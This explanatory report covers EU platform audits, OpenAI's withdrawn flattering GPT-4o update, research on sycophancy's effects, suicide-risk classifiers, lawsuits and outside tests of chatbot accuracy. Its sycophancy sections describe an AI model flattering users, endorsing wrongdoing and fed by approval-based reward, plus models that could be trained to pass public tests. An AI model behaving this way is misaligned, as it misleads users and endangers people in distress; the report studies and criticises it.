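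That last step needs changing, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Suppose a platform obeys the law, and 20% of the advertisements minors see match their interests by chance, compared with 30% for adults. With 100 advertisements in each group, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would miss this difference about half the time, and the platform would then be wrongly accused. Comparing minors with one another would be better. If 15-year-olds who watch gaming videos get clearly more gaming advertisements than 15-year-olds who watch fitness videos, their viewing probably influences which advertisements they see. Researchers would still have to rule out advertisements chosen to match the current video rather than the viewer.

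Neither version would catch a 14-year-old who claims to be 20, because the simulated minors all give their true age. Someone would have to test separately how well the platform detects false ages.

### Better audits

The third round of reports was out by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) built a public library, described in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, that lets an AI assistant search the reports across companies and years and cite the relevant pages. This should make it easier to spot an auditor that has quietly changed a test or stopped giving an opinion. KPMG's count of the second round appeared about two months after the reports, so a similar count of the third may follow in early 2027.

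Fixed benchmarks would help most with the simpler duties. The Commission could decide how many hours count as "prompt" and how many violations count as "frequent", so that auditors could apply the same numbers to every platform. Zornetta reports that large audit firms asked for common criteria before the first round of audits because they expected the results to be hard to compare without them. Benchmarks for systemic risks are harder to write, and Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid ones may suit some platforms badly and become outdated as algorithms change. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are a start, and KPMG expects auditors to use them as their main benchmark.

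If the Commission appointed the auditors and platforms still paid them, auditors would no longer be tempted to please a client. This change alone would not end the disclaimers, because EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, all belong to the group that recommends them. The Commission would also have to state that an investigation does not excuse auditors from testing a duty. It could do that now, at almost no cost, and should do so first.

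The ten-year rotation limit prevents an auditor from growing too close to a client, but it doesn't stop the client from replacing the auditor much sooner, as X did with FTI after one year. A fixed term of, say, four years would be better, with a compulsory change at the end and no early dismissal unless the Commission agrees. An auditor could then publish a harsh first report without losing the contract for the second.

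Behavioural tests should also be compulsory for recommenders. Holznagel says the current rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" after their other checks. He argues that an open investigation should raise such doubts, but auditors have treated it as a reason to stop. Behavioural tests have the weaknesses already seen in audits of TikTok. They also cannot show whether a company's compliance officer has any authority, so conventional audits would still be needed.

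*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) proposes another direct check, in which auditors sample posts and have them analysed for legal violations. A sample taken before moderation shows what people are trying to upload, and one taken afterwards shows what the moderators missed. This would work well for measuring illegal content, but it would not detect a feed that shows a teenager sixty permitted dieting videos in a day. To detect that, auditors would have to sample what individual users see over time.

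The Commission has an opportunity to make such changes. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week call for evidence on how the law has performed, including what role outside groups should play in enforcing it (Scott, 2026, *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). It must complete the review by November 2027. The outcome will affect ChatGPT as well as social media, because the Commission added ChatGPT to the services under its strictest rules in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT will therefore also need an Article 37 auditor.

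## ChatGPT's flattering update and its users in distress

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, although it had done well in most tests before release.

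This fault is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. An assistant that agrees with everything is a minor annoyance to someone planning a holiday, but it could be dangerous for someone who believes strangers are spying on them or who is thinking about suicide.

### How the update got through

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave a much fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

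OpenAI shapes how a model responds partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

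A simplified example shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that training scores each reply for quality and for user approval, and gives approval a weight $w$. An honest reply gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. Their total scores are

$$\text{honest} = 8 - 3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 6 + 3w,$$

so the honest reply wins as long as $w$ is below one third. If $w$ starts at 20% and each of two changes adds ten percentage points, the honest reply still wins after either change alone. After both, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Engineers who tested the changes separately would have approved them both. Waymo's school bus fault also came from an interaction, between new software and an older feature.

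OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks:

| Stage | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers felt that it was "slightly off" |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentioned no problem |
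| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the concerns of a few testers, and it launched the update because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

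OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. It watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, engineers quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

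OpenAI reacted quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a fault that lasted less than a week could reach many people. A slower rollout would have helped if someone had read what users wrote as well as counting their ratings. If OpenAI had released the update to 2% of users for the first week, about 10 million people would have had it.

### Why approval was a poor proxy

A thumbs-up records how a person feels about one reply just after reading it. If an assistant tells a man that he was right to shout at his sister, he may well give the reply a thumbs-up, and OpenAI will get no rating from his sister. He may regret the advice a month later, but he is unlikely to change his rating.

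A larger trial would not have solved this problem, because adding users reduces random error but not a consistent bias in their ratings. It would only have made OpenAI more confident in a bad decision. The new reward signal had also brought the same preference into training, so OpenAI was in effect both training and testing the model on whether it pleased users.

The automated tests missed the flaw because none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a written requirement but no test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

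OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users opt in to trying new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to block a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' judgement and the user trial looks good. This last promise is the most valuable because it would have stopped this release, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since OpenAI's own staff decide how serious a concern must be to block a launch.

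Another promise, to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, is less reassuring because people can be satisfied for months with an assistant that always takes their side. A better check would use the method that Williams and colleagues later tried at OpenAI, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in past conversations. Reviewers could then count how often the model flatters people, without relying on user satisfaction.

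### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied both how common flattery is and what it does to people. They gave 11 AI models three sets of questions and statements and measured the "action endorsement rate":

$$\frac{\text{replies that explicitly endorse what the user did}}{\text{replies that explicitly endorse it} + \text{replies that explicitly reject it}}$$

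One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

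The 51% figure alone cannot distinguish flattery from bad judgement, because a model that chose verdicts at random would side with the author half the time. Researchers would also need to test the models on posts where the forum had cleared the author, to see whether they wrongly condemned those authors about as often. The models also had to answer this set with a bare verdict, according to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, whereas a real user would get several paragraphs.

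Another set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. The average endorsement rate was 47%, counting only replies that took an explicit position. The typical model gave only 1,432 such replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements. The researchers report that treating the omitted replies in other ways gave the same overall pattern.

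They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of these, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the model instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

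| | Imagined disputes | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

(These figures compare people who got the flattering version with those who got the critical one.)

Participants who had the critical version were also more likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person (75% compared with 50%). Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human changed the effect on their judgement. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more willing to use the assistant again. This is strong evidence that a user trial like OpenAI's will tend to favour the more flattering version.

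The experiments had no neutral assistant for comparison, an important limitation that the researchers acknowledge. Some of the gap may have come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew whether the participants had been in the wrong, so some of those who felt less guilty may have been right. The study also measured what people intended to do after a single session about a fairly minor conflict. It shows that flattery can shift people's judgement in the short term, but it doesn't show how months of flattery would affect a marriage or somebody with delusions.

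The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them. The researchers made their questions and scoring procedure public, so anyone can run the same test on a new release, but a developer can also train a model to pass it. Testers could usefully add a test that describes the same quarrel twice, once from each side. If the assistant tells the tenant that the landlord is being unreasonable, and tells the landlord the same about the tenant, it is agreeing with whoever is asking. Testers could write new quarrels for every release without having to decide who was right.

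### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some people in more than one group.

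These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, because many people were probably already distressed when they turned to it. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. But if the rate stayed the same, every additional 100 million weekly users would include 150,000 people with signs of suicidal planning.

OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use. It did not publish the rate before or after the change, so outsiders cannot work out how many remain. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

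More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models. Clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A rise from 77% to 91% is probably a real improvement by OpenAI's standards, but clinicians would dispute many individual verdicts, so the exact score should not be relied on much.

### Why long conversations are harder

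A tester can send one message about suicide and check that the assistant responds kindly, refuses to give instructions and suggests a helpline. This test gives little evidence of how the assistant will respond to the two-hundredth message in a conversation that has lasted for weeks.

A safeguard might weaken for several reasons. A language model bases each reply on all of the conversation it can see, so hundreds of intimate or despairing messages can outweigh its safety training, especially if that training used mostly short exchanges. If the assistant makes one mistake, such as agreeing that nobody else understands the user, that reply becomes part of the text it continues from, which makes similar replies more likely. The danger may also not be visible in any single message. A user might mention on Monday that he cannot sleep, say on Wednesday that he has given away his guitar, and ask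 on Friday for help with a letter to his parents.

A longer conversation also gives the assistant more opportunities to fail. If it replies unsafely to one risky message in 500, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 300 risky messages is $1 - 0.998^{300}$, or about 45%. If each mistake makes the next more likely, the average number of failures will be higher than if they were independent.

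Testers can examine whole conversations with multi-turn tests, which take two main forms. In a replay, testers give the model a long recorded conversation and have it write the next reply. Replays are inexpensive and repeatable, but another model wrote the assistant's earlier replies, and the tested model's own replies might have led the conversation elsewhere. In a simulation, a second AI model plays a user with a personality, a history and a goal, and the two converse for as long as the testers like, so the conversation can develop in response to what the assistant does. But a simulated user may give up too easily, or be more explicit about its intentions than a frightened teenager would be. Waymo has the same difficulty with its simulated pedestrians. In both kinds of test, a human or another AI model then scores the replies. They should also score the conversation as a whole, since replies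 that are acceptable individually can still amount to encouragement together.

OpenAI created a set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail them. It estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in these conversations. That is encouraging for such a hard test, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether the figure is a share of replies or of conversations. If it is a share of replies, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 such replies would have a 64% chance of at least one failure at 95% reliability.

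Because tests cannot anticipate every conversation, companies also use live classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that read messages as they arrive and estimate the risk. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system can show a helpline number, end the conversation, alert a person or switch to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI began to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A classifier that scores one message at a time would probably miss the man who gave away his guitar. One that keeps a running total of warning signs would have a better chance of catching such a case, but it would also raise more false alarms about people who simply talk to ChatGPT a lot.

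### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suicidal planning is rare among ChatGPT's users, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag people who are not planning suicide. Of 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million are at risk. A classifier that correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would find 1,080,000 at-risk users and miss 120,000. It would also flag about 8 million other people, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

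OpenAI can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the people who need help. With invented but plausible detection rates, the trade-off looks like this:

| Threshold | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (finds 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,080,000 | 120,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% |
| Medium (finds 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 840,000 | 360,000 | 799,000 | 51% |
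| High (finds 40%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 480,000 | 720,000 | 80,000 | 86% |

The right threshold depends on what the company does after an alarm. Showing a helpline number to somebody who does not need it does little harm, so the threshold for that response can be low. Sending the police to somebody's home, or telling a teenager's parents, can do serious harm if the classifier is wrong. A company should use several thresholds and keep the most intrusive responses for the clearest cases, preferably after a trained person has read the conversation.

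False alarms also make it hard to know how common the problem is. If OpenAI's measurement wrongly counted 0.05% of users, those errors would make up a third of its 0.15% estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

Missed cases are even harder to count, because nothing has flagged them. Reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations that the classifier passed as safe. With the low threshold in the table, a sample of 10,000 users whose conversations passed would contain, on average, only one or two people at risk. To measure the miss rate precisely, reviewers would have to read the private conversations of a great many people, nearly all of them not at risk. A company could reduce that number by sampling more heavily from conversations that came close to the threshold, then correcting the estimate for the uneven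 sampling.

### The Raine case

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT guided their son to his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents also allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

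On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards that it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and helps users reach emergency services. It wrote, "Our top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse."

At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered that Raine be coordinated with other California suits that accuse ChatGPT of causing mental harm. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, including the Raines, says in its *Case Update* that the cases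 concern GPT-4o generally. The flattering version was in use for less than a week, so it accounts for at most a small part of the alleged harm.

The litigation is moving slowly. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' four lead lawyers and six-member steering committee only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expect these to join the same proceeding.

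Stored conversations could give courts much better evidence than regulators had in most of the car crashes. A complete transcript records what the assistant wrote and when, but it can't establish what the person would have done without the assistant, which is likely to be the hardest question in many of these cases. A single exchange can also make the assistant look more or less harmful than it was, so jurors would need to see whether it repeatedly encouraged the person or repeatedly urged them to get help.

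### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the eight complaints, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of testing its models too little before release and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

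The states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people to make them dependent on ChatGPT. The April update is fairly weak support for this, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and publicly explained what had gone wrong. It better supports the complaint about testing, because OpenAI released the update without testing for a risk its own staff had been discussing.

In separate suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot is not liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept the first argument, it could defeat the product liability claims in cases like Raine, but it would do less to protect OpenAI from the states' main claim, which concerns what the company told the public.

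The eight October suits are seven weeks old, and no court has decided whether their allegations are true. Florida's case is further along. A federal judge sent it back to the state courts in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state asked for an emergency order (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*).

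A ban on minors would need reliable age checks and would cut off teenagers who use ChatGPT for schoolwork or have found it helpful. A narrower order could require OpenAI to give an independent examiner its results from long conversations with simulated teenagers and its classifiers' rates of missed cases and false alarms. That would address the states' central complaint, that the public has had to take OpenAI's word for ChatGPT's safety.

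The suits may also discourage companies from being candid. The states already quote OpenAI's own admissions about AI agents that misbehaved, and a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish less after its next failure. Outsiders know that the expert testers had doubts about the April update mainly because OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of it. If the law required such accounts, they would depend less on a company's goodwill.

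## Testing assistants' answers from outside

Anyone can ask a chatbot a factual question and check the answer without the developer's permission. In 2025 and 2026, fact-checkers, broadcasters and researchers did this thousands of times and reported error rates from under 10% to nearly 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which questions they asked and what they counted as an error.

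### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, which puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives results from the first ten weeks. The benchmark covers five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Staff graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They used five criteria:

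- Factuality: the claims are accurate and fit the evidence.
- Transparency: the chatbot admits uncertainty, names good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, or the chatbot recognises that it may not be.
- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
- Civic responsibility: answers on democratic questions are balanced and do not spread misinformation.

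The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom where its four nations have different ones. (Prescription charges, for example, differ between Wales and England.) In one case a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

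The title refers to a chatbot getting a question wrong one day and right the next, an inconsistency that daily repetition can expose. Consistency is only worth having alongside the other criteria, because a chatbot could give last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks and still be consistent. A chatbot should also change its answer when the government changes the rate.

### Chance or change

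An assistant's answer to the same question can change from one day to the next because the model chooses its words partly at random, the developer has replaced the model, the search engine has returned different pages, or somebody has edited one of those pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six chatbots on current BBC news and found that they cited English Wikipedia most often overall, even though five of the six BBC services it used publish in other languages. One edit to English Wikipedia could therefore change answers in several languages.

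A tester cannot separate these causes with a single test. Suppose a chatbot never changes and answers a certain question correctly 80% of the time, independently each day. The chance that it is wrong one day and right the next is $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 16%. Over ten weeks that should happen about 11 times, and a tester who saw only one of those pairs of days might report that the developer had fixed a fault.

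Asking the same question ten times a day would help testers tell real changes from random variation. A rise from two wrong answers on Sunday to three on Monday looks like chance, but a drop from ten to none means that something changed. A tester who saved the cited pages has a good chance of finding out what.

Testers who collect one answer a day need a longer run. If the chatbot gets 28 of 35 answers right in the first five weeks and 25 of 35 in the next five, the drop means little, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. A fall from 28 to 17 would arise by chance less than once in 100 comparisons. But testing five models on 22 questions makes 110 comparisons, so about one of them could show a shift that unlikely even if nothing had changed. Daily answers also may not be independent. If a chatbot relies on the same out-of-date page all week, seven wrong answers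 are hardly better evidence than one.

Repeating a test matters even when the questions stay the same and the model has no web access. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on some of its benchmarks and publishes the average with a margin of error. Google DeepMind's new test, Humanity's First Exam, tests reliability by measuring how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a competitor's model has the best score, 92.4%. The standard is demanding because a model that answers correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row.

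Full Fact's design gives a good picture of how assistants answer its 22 questions, but a poor one of how they answer others. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models more broadly, using more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers that it generated from the British government's website. It found high variance and "long tails", meaning unusual failures that a short list of questions would probably miss. A public service that wanted to use a chatbot would need both kinds of test.

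### Errors compared with what?

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each asked 30 questions, such as "Who is the pope?" Their journalists graded more than 2,700 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and separation of opinion from fact.

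The EBU reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. An answer can be true and still cite a page that does not support it, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

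The 45% figure measures the assistants against an ideal answer, but people who give up on a chatbot will turn to another source that also makes mistakes. The BBC had run an earlier round, so the EBU could at least compare the assistants with their own past performance. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

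The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted only complete failures when comparing the chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines on that measure. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links beneath them.

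This baseline makes the test more useful than most, but it is lenient to both search engines and chatbots. A search engine passes if it returns one reliable link among several false ones, regardless of which link the user clicks, and a chatbot passes if it adds a caveat to an answer that is otherwise propaganda. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the invented story to a French magazine and did not mention doubts about it until the sixth paragraph.

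The sample is also small. If all 180 chatbot answers were independent, the margin of error on three-quarters would be about 6 percentage points. But a chatbot that answers one question about a story wrongly may well answer the other wrongly too, and the chatbots may draw on the same websites. If the answers about each story were always all right or all wrong, there would in effect be only 15 observations, and the margin would be about 22 points. Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so NPR's finding that they usually failed to debunk the stories is based on at most 14 summaries.

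Tests before the American midterm elections show how much the choice of questions can affect the result. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots on voting rules. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the findings, which NPR had reported. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) describes a review of 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers news and politics more widely, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests chatbots only on claims known to be false.

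| Source | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins | Voter guides | Basic information wrong | Up to 48% |
| EBU | News | A significant problem of any of five kinds | 45% |
| Forum AI | News and politics | At least one verifiable factual error | About 30% |
| NewsGuard | Ten false claims | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| Bot Mutiny | Voting rules | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
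| Bot Mutiny | Voting rules | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The last two rows describe the same answers. The 5.9% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for a registration deadline, although it averages over very different products. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

### What a hallucination rate measures

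A chatbot can avoid errors by declining to answer, so an error rate means little without the refusal rate. In September 2025, NewsGuard compared two of its yearly audits and found that chatbots no longer declined any of its questions and 35% of their answers were now wrong.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis separates ignorance from guessing with a figure it calls the "hallucination rate":

$$H = \frac{\text{questions answered wrongly}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

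The firm's AA-Omniscience test measures the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 50% at maximum effort, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% at high effort and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. When Astra did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining, while Argon rarely did.

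It is easy to misread 59% as the share of all answers that are wrong. That share also depends on how much the model knows, as three invented models show:

| Correct answers out of 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 59% | 12 |
| 40 | 11% | 7 |
| 95 | 100% | 5 |

The third model gives the fewest wrong answers, even though it guesses whenever it lacks the answer. Users may still be better off with the second model for medical or legal questions, because it usually warns them when it lacks the answer.

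Instructions also affect how much a model guesses. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI tells models in the prompt that "there's no penalty for being wrong" and reports only the share of correct answers. This is a sensible measure of knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, got 55.7% of the questions right on a Google test and 64.3% of those it attempted, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. It declined only 13% of the questions, and its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition works out at about 70%.

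### The developers' objections

Google told NPR that the propaganda questions were "rare" and not representative of normal use. That is a fair reason not to apply NPR's failure rate to all questions, but rare questions can still lead to many wrong answers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. If one user in 1,000 asked one such question a month, and a quarter of the answers were wrong, 625,000 people a month would get a wrong answer.

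In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked AI assistants about fakes and false claims that were circulating online, and identified 39 major errors. Some persisted after it published a correction. Grok, for example, still treated an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real. Google and OpenAI objected because the trial used outdated models and reached them through an API, the connection that software developers use, instead of the public apps. The objection has some merit, because an app may search the web or follow instructions that the API version lacks. NewsGuard avoided this problem in the July test by typing its questions into the chatbots by hand, but this is slow and makes daily repetition expensive.

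How to grade the answers is harder to settle. Google argued that many of the answers NPR marked as failures had offered useful context and links. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, which tested three chatbots on the 2024 British election, found that different ways of grading accuracy give different results. Automated grading is quicker but adds errors of its own. Forum AI graded 12,542 answers with AI judges that agreed with its experts 86% of the time. If a judge misgraded 14% of correct answers and 14% of incorrect ones, a chatbot with a true error rate of 10% would appear to have one of 21%. Forum AI's lowest factual error rate for any model was 9%, which is too low for its judges to have made both kinds of mistake that often when checking for factual errors. Readers still cannot correct the other rates without knowing which kind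 of mistake the judges made more often.

Anthropic replied to Forum AI's test by asking to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Testers should agree to such requests, and Full Fact already publishes its questions and model answers. But a company can then fix those particular answers. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Repeating the test would show an improvement even if Bing handled every other false story as before. Testers could publish most of their questions, withhold the rest, and check whether answers to the withheld questions also improve.

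Outsiders cannot calculate an assistant's overall error rate because only the companies know how often users ask each type of question. Full Fact and the EBU can estimate error rates for the types they choose, but an overall rate has to weight each type by its share of users' questions, much as Waymo's human benchmark weights each part of a city by the miles Waymo's cars drive there. The companies also know which version each user gets, and how often people open a cited page or ask again. OpenAI has used past conversations to forecast faults before a release, so it clearly can count what people ask about. Companies could publish each subject's share of questions, for subjects such as voting, benefits and medicines, without revealing anyone's conversation. Google could then show how rare the propaganda questions are.

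## AI hurricane forecasts checked against actual storms

A hurricane forecast is far easier to judge than a chatbot because it gives a position and wind speed for a stated hour, and anyone can later compare them with the actual storm. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has long scored its own forecasters and their computer models this way, and now scores AI models too.

### Who issues the forecast

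NHC issues the official forecast for tropical cyclones (which include hurricanes and typhoons) in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Every six hours, its forecasters predict where a storm's centre will be and how strong its winds will be at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead.

Hurricane forecasters consult many computer models. A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses a supercomputer to solve equations for how it will change. An AI model starts from a similar estimate but applies patterns it learned from decades of weather data. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

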